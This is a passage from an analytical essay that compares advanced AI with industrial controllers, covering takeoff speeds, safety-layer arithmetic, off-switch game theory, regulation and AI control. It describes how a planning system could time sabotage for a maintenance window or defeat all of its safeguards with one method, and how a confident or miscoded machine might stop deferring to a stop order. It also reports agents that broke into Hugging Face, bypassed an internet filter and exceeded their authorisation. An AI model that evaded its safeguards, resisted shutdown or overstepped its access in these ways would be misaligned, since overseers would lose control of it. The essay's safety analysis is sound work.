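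However, the calculation is sensitive to the return to research. If that were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan, Winter and colleagues use, the threshold would fall to about 8% per point, just below the estimated 9%. This comparison is rough because the two papers may not measure research effort in the same way. Even so, the gap between the estimate and the threshold is smaller than the uncertainty about the threshold. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising. In the note, two of them say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

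The evidence therefore suggests that the loop exists and is getting stronger, but probably can't yet sustain itself. Forecasters disagree about what comes next. In August 2025 the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines better software with more chips, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May this year Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

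An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves rapidly at work that a program can check, such as speeding up code and proving theorems, but not at messier work. A system could then improve its own software quickly without getting better at running a hospital. It would satisfy the condition for self-sustaining growth without being a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

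### Four ways it could go

Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he argued that once an AI could improve its own design well enough, a single project might pull ahead of the rest of the world in weeks or even hours. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then his colleagues, wrote more cautiously that human-level AI would lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity. Yudkowsky explains the jump by the strength of the feedback, which is a quantity with a critical value. In Adler's terms, the difference would therefore again be superficial, though it would probably look like a difference in kind to anyone watching.

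Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted fast but continuous growth in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse, and it will already have large effects. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so his "slow" takeoff would still be faster than any past growth of the world economy. This prediction fits the view that AI systems differ only in degree, because each system would closely resemble the one before it. The feedback could still pass its critical value during this growth, perhaps without any noticeable change at the time.

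Hanson doubts that one project could get far ahead of the rest. He thinks useful abilities consist of many separate improvements, which different firms make and then sell to or copy from one another. Growth would therefore spread through many systems, much as industrial automation spread through many factories. It could still be fast. In a 2008 article, Hanson suggested that the economy might one day double every few months, or even every week. His view is consistent with competing systems differing only in degree, and any break would be in how the whole economy grows.

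Progress could also level off. Anthropic's essay on AI that builds AI includes a case in which growth flattens or energy and chips run short. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company thinks this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. That is weak evidence, since growth in the toy model with a ceiling doesn't flatten until shortly before it stops. Politics could also halt growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of this year. A plateau would rule out only the differences that depend on capabilities beyond it. If AI learned to do its own research before progress levelled off, people would still have to deal with a machine unlike any PLC, but not with an intelligence explosion.

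### Speed and kind

The speed of a takeoff doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would differ in kind from a PLC. A threshold can be crossed slowly, as it was in the first nuclear reactor. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite a little at a time, gradually raising the average number of new fissions that each fission caused. While that number was below 1, the reaction levelled off after each step. When it reached about 1.0006, the reaction began to double about every two minutes and would have kept growing if Fermi hadn't shut it down after 28 minutes.

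Yudkowsky uses the same reactor as a warning, because its reaction grew slowly only because a small share of neutrons emerge seconds late. If each fission had triggered somewhat more fissions on average, the reaction could have grown without those late neutrons, and its doubling time would have been a fraction of a second. The months that companies spend on training and testing similarly slow the feedback in AI research. If companies cut those months to days, the same feedback would produce a much faster takeoff, even though they would still be on the same side of the threshold.

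A sudden, large jump in capability can also be a difference only in degree, as when a factory replaces a pump overnight with one that moves ten times as much water. Likewise, an AI company that suddenly got ten times as many chips could release a model far ahead of its last one without any feedback from self-improvement.

The threshold in the toy model is also a property of a whole research process, including its chips, data and staff, and not of any one program. Two companies might build identical superintelligent systems, one after three months of explosive growth and the other after thirty years of slow work. Both systems would differ from a PLC in the same ways, but the slower company would have had far more time to test each version before building the next.

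## Whether safeguards built for controllers would still work

Extra time to test each version helps only if engineers can stop a version that fails. They have half a century of practice at stopping plants whose controllers have gone wrong. But that practice relies on the controller not trying to interfere with its safeguards, which an AI system that makes plans may do.

### Layers of protection

An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds, like the relay circuit that runs a motor only while a guard is shut. The NOT TankFull in the pump's rung is an interlock too, but it runs on the same PLC as the rest of the program, so one fault in the PLC can disable it. Engineers therefore add safeguards that don't depend on the controller. An emergency stop button, for example, usually breaks the circuit that powers the motor, so it works whatever the PLC is computing. The motor also stops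 if the button's wire snaps.

Suppose the tank holds acid and has three safeguards for occasions when the PLC fails to stop the pump:

- An alarm sounds and an operator switches the pump off. This fails 1 time in 10.
- A second float switch cuts the pump's power. This fails 1 time in 100.
- A separate safety controller closes the inlet valve. This also fails 1 time in 100.

If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

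0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when the plant needs its safeguards. If the PLC fails to stop the pump once in ten years, the acid overflows about once in a million years.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety equipment, grades safeguards by safety integrity level (SIL). For a safeguard that a plant rarely needs, SIL 1 means it fails on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, which means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The float switch and the safety controller in the example are on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

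The weak point in this arithmetic is independence. Suppose the safety controller relies on the same make of float switch, which the acid corrodes, and this shared cause accounts for a tenth of the failures of both safeguards. They then fail together from corrosion with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and by coincidence with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. For all three layers the result is

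0.1 × (0.001 + 0.000081) ≈ 0.000108

or about once in 9,300 demands. That is nearly eleven times as often as before, although each safeguard on its own is exactly as reliable as it was.

### Safeguards that the system can model

These figures also depend on failures being accidental. Suppose maintenance staff take the second float switch out of service for testing on one day in a hundred. An accidental overfill has a 1% chance of falling on that day. A planner that knew the maintenance schedule and had some reason to overfill the tank could wait for that day, when the switch would give no protection however good its record.

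A planner might also find one method that defeats every layer. If such a method works on 1 demand in 100, the three layers fail together about once in 100 demands instead of once in 100,000. Adding more layers of the same sort would make almost no difference.

In 2017, human attackers put malware, now known as Triton, into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. It would have let them disable the system that shuts the plant down in an emergency. They were discovered only because some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. The controllers had a physical key that can block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allows it. Safety engineers therefore already have to plan for intelligent opponents, but with an advanced AI system, the opponent could be the system they are trying to control.

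How much this matters depends on what the system can reach. Suppose an AI agent decides when to fill the tank, and its request replaces the Start button:

Pump = (AgentRequest OR Pump_previous) AND NOT Stop AND NOT TankFull

The earlier proof still holds whatever the agent requests and however intelligent it is, so with this wiring a superintelligence could do no more to a full tank than a person holding down the button.

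But the proof covers only the program as written and the variable TankFull. It doesn't cover an agent that can edit the ladder program or send a technician a work order to move the float switch. An ordinary PLC can't do either, so it can't influence its own safeguards. Engineers have to deliberately keep an AI agent from influencing its safeguards, and every new permission makes this harder.

### The off-switch game

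Some researchers have tried to design a machine that would leave its safeguards alone even if it could reach them. Earlier researchers tried to make a machine indifferent to its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead tried to give it a reason to keep the switch working.

In their model, a robot's goal is to do what is good for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

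Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to a person and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person knows whether the action is good or bad, they will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for their decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better with a working off switch because the person's decision gives it information about the action's value.

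This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can turn into a disadvantage if the person makes mistakes.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain of +10 gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect judge. With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting does better to wait only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. If the robot is 60% confident, the person must be wrong less than 40% of the time, and if it is 95% confident, less than 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

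So a robot whose confidence rises smoothly can still stop deferring abruptly, once that confidence passes a threshold. This would be a superficial difference in kind in Adler's sense. A superintelligence that was right far more often than its operators, and knew it, would be past that threshold. If its confidence were justified, the person would on average be better off without its deference, but a badly mistaken machine may be just as confident.

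Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the model, exaggerated uncertainty gives the robot more reason to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. A company that sells AI agents would have a commercial reason to make them less hesitant.

### Where the argument breaks down

The robot in the game has the right goal and an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty, but a safeguard is most needed when one of these is wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) supposes a 10% chance that a programmer has swapped a plus and a minus. In his example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person. A machine with the error calculates the −50 as +54. It takes the action in either case, and an order to stop gives it no reason to change course. The disaster happens in 5% of games,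 for an average loss of 2.5 per game across all games, which is more than the person can gain from the rest.

Carey then wires the machine to obey a stop order regardless of what it believes. The person can now choose a safe action worth 1 and stop any machine that does something else, which raises the average to 0.9. Factories already use emergency stops of this kind. Carey argues that safety should depend on one small verified part, not on all of the machine's beliefs being correct. However, if the faulty machine can find a route that avoids the point where the stop order works, it takes that route and the −50 returns.

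The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, and only the user knows which system the computer has. The payoffs are as follows.

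| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks first, the user should say no on the old system and yes on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, since old code can do little harm. So an assistant may have good reason to act without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational and the assistant fully shares the user's interests.

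If the assistant could tell the user everything it knew, it could safely leave every decision to the user. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the user somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best assistant defer less often. A superintelligence would presumably know a great deal that it couldn't explain to an operator in the time available.

Even the argument that information is always worth having depends on assumptions. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, notes that a machine may prefer not to learn if it gives extra weight to worst cases or doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly. It may also misunderstand a user's answer. Suppose an assistant estimates that a hotel is worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant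 mishears more than about 1.2% of answers, asking becomes the worse choice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves mention another gap. If the robot can learn what the person wants in some other way, it may disable the switch, find out, and only then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* also cites a later result that the safeguard works only if the robot loses nothing by asking. A machine that could finish a job in a minute loses time if it has to wait an hour for a person to reply.

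The off-switch game is therefore a good reason to build uncertainty into machines, but it can't replace a switch that works without the machine's cooperation. It is also unclear how far the game applies to language models, since Neth notes that nothing in their design obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. They might instead defer because developers rewarded them for it in training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers it plausible that such training makes deference stable, but this is an empirical claim that the game can neither prove nor refute.

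### What standards and regulators say

A program with a bug fails every time the same circumstances arise, whereas a worn valve fails at random. IEC 61508 therefore lists methods for writing and checking programs rather than simply assigning failure rates to software, and it requires stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults in anything above SIL 1.

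Testing alone would be a slow substitute. To be 95% sure that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure. They could run a language model 3,000 times in an afternoon, but the tests would have to resemble the emergencies the plant will have, and engineers would have to repeat them after retraining the model.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is meant to connect AI with these standards but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first, extra measures might make up for what is missing in the second, and no known measures are enough for the third. The report also considers how the AI is used, from carrying out a safety function to working in a separate system that can't affect one. A small neural network with proven properties might belong in the first or second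 class. A large language model in charge of an emergency shutdown would probably belong in the third, but the same model could draft maintenance reports on a separate system without affecting the plant's safety.

American, Australian and other agencies give blunter advice. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because the models are unreliable and can make up plausible but false information. The agencies don't suggest that a model would resist correction, so their advice is compatible with AI differing from programmable controllers only in degree, and more reliable models could in principle make the advice obsolete.

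The remedies they propose, which are voluntary, would also be familiar to a plant engineer. Operators should keep the ability to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control, set limits beyond which the AI is removed from control, and keep a person involved where AI actively controls equipment. The plant should send data out to the AI without giving it standing access to the plant's network. CISA warns that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it.

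The EU's Machinery Regulation becomes binding on 20 January 2027. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but six categories need an outside assessor. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, one of these is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", and another is machines with such systems built in. The wording clearly fits a safety system that keeps learning in the factory. It fits less well when the system's parameters are fixed after training, although such a system can be just as hard to check.

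Under a law that took effect on 27 July this year, machines will no longer have to meet the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI directly, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Instead, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers may have to get outside assessments for up to a year and a half before those requirements exist. Until then, they can rely on standards written for the AI Act, where there are any.

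The same law redefines "safety component" in the AI Act. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that only improves performance or convenience isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI system that did the job of Taum Sauk's pump controller would count as one, even if its owner had bought it to generate more electricity.

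### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think safeguards of this general kind are enough. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that people can control AI without solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to have the aims its makers intended. They argue that such control doesn't seem to be particularly hard or to require scientific breakthroughs. They want many of the limits on an AI system to be outside it, so that it can't remove them by improving its own design.

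Their original essay lists methods that engineers already use. For an agent that looks after pumps, they would work like this:

- Audits: engineers test the agent before using it and later examine records of what it did.
- Fail-safes: if the agent stops responding or leaves its permitted range, the plant returns to a safe state.
- Least privilege: the agent gets only the access its task needs, so it might read the alarm log but not change a PLC program.
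- Formal verification: a model checker proves that the program between the agent and the pump enforces its limits.

The rung containing the agent's request shows that this can work. Nobody can prove much about a large language model, but a few lines of ladder logic between the model and the pump make such a proof unnecessary. The approach is less convincing for an agent that writes software or runs a company, because the agent needs broad access to be useful and no short formula describes what it must not do.

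After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because people decided to stop and were able to. But they are weak evidence that people could pause a system able to foresee the pause and act to prevent it.

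OpenAI's next pause is a bigger problem for their view. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run on 20 September got past an internet filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The filter was the kind of external limit they recommend, and it failed against a system far short of superintelligence. But OpenAI stopped the run, so the filter was not the only safeguard. The company then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. On either account, OpenAI had concluded that its existing safeguards weren't enough. The new ones could still be ordinary, such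 as a better filter, so the pause is stronger evidence against the claim that control is easy than against the claim that it is possible.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reports that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Testing before release worked here, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the result does not support the hope that newer models will respect their limits without enforcement.

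OpenAI has also called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The proposal supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI can borrow its methods from older industries. It fits less well with their view that control isn't particularly hard, because developers would have to show that their controls work before running a system.

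For the acid tank, engineers could support a safety case with failure rates, wiring diagrams and a proof about the rung. For an agent with wide access to a company's computers, they would also have to show that it couldn't defeat several layers of protection with the same method. They can't show this with failure records from older plants, because the equipment in those plants didn't search for ways to defeat its safeguards.
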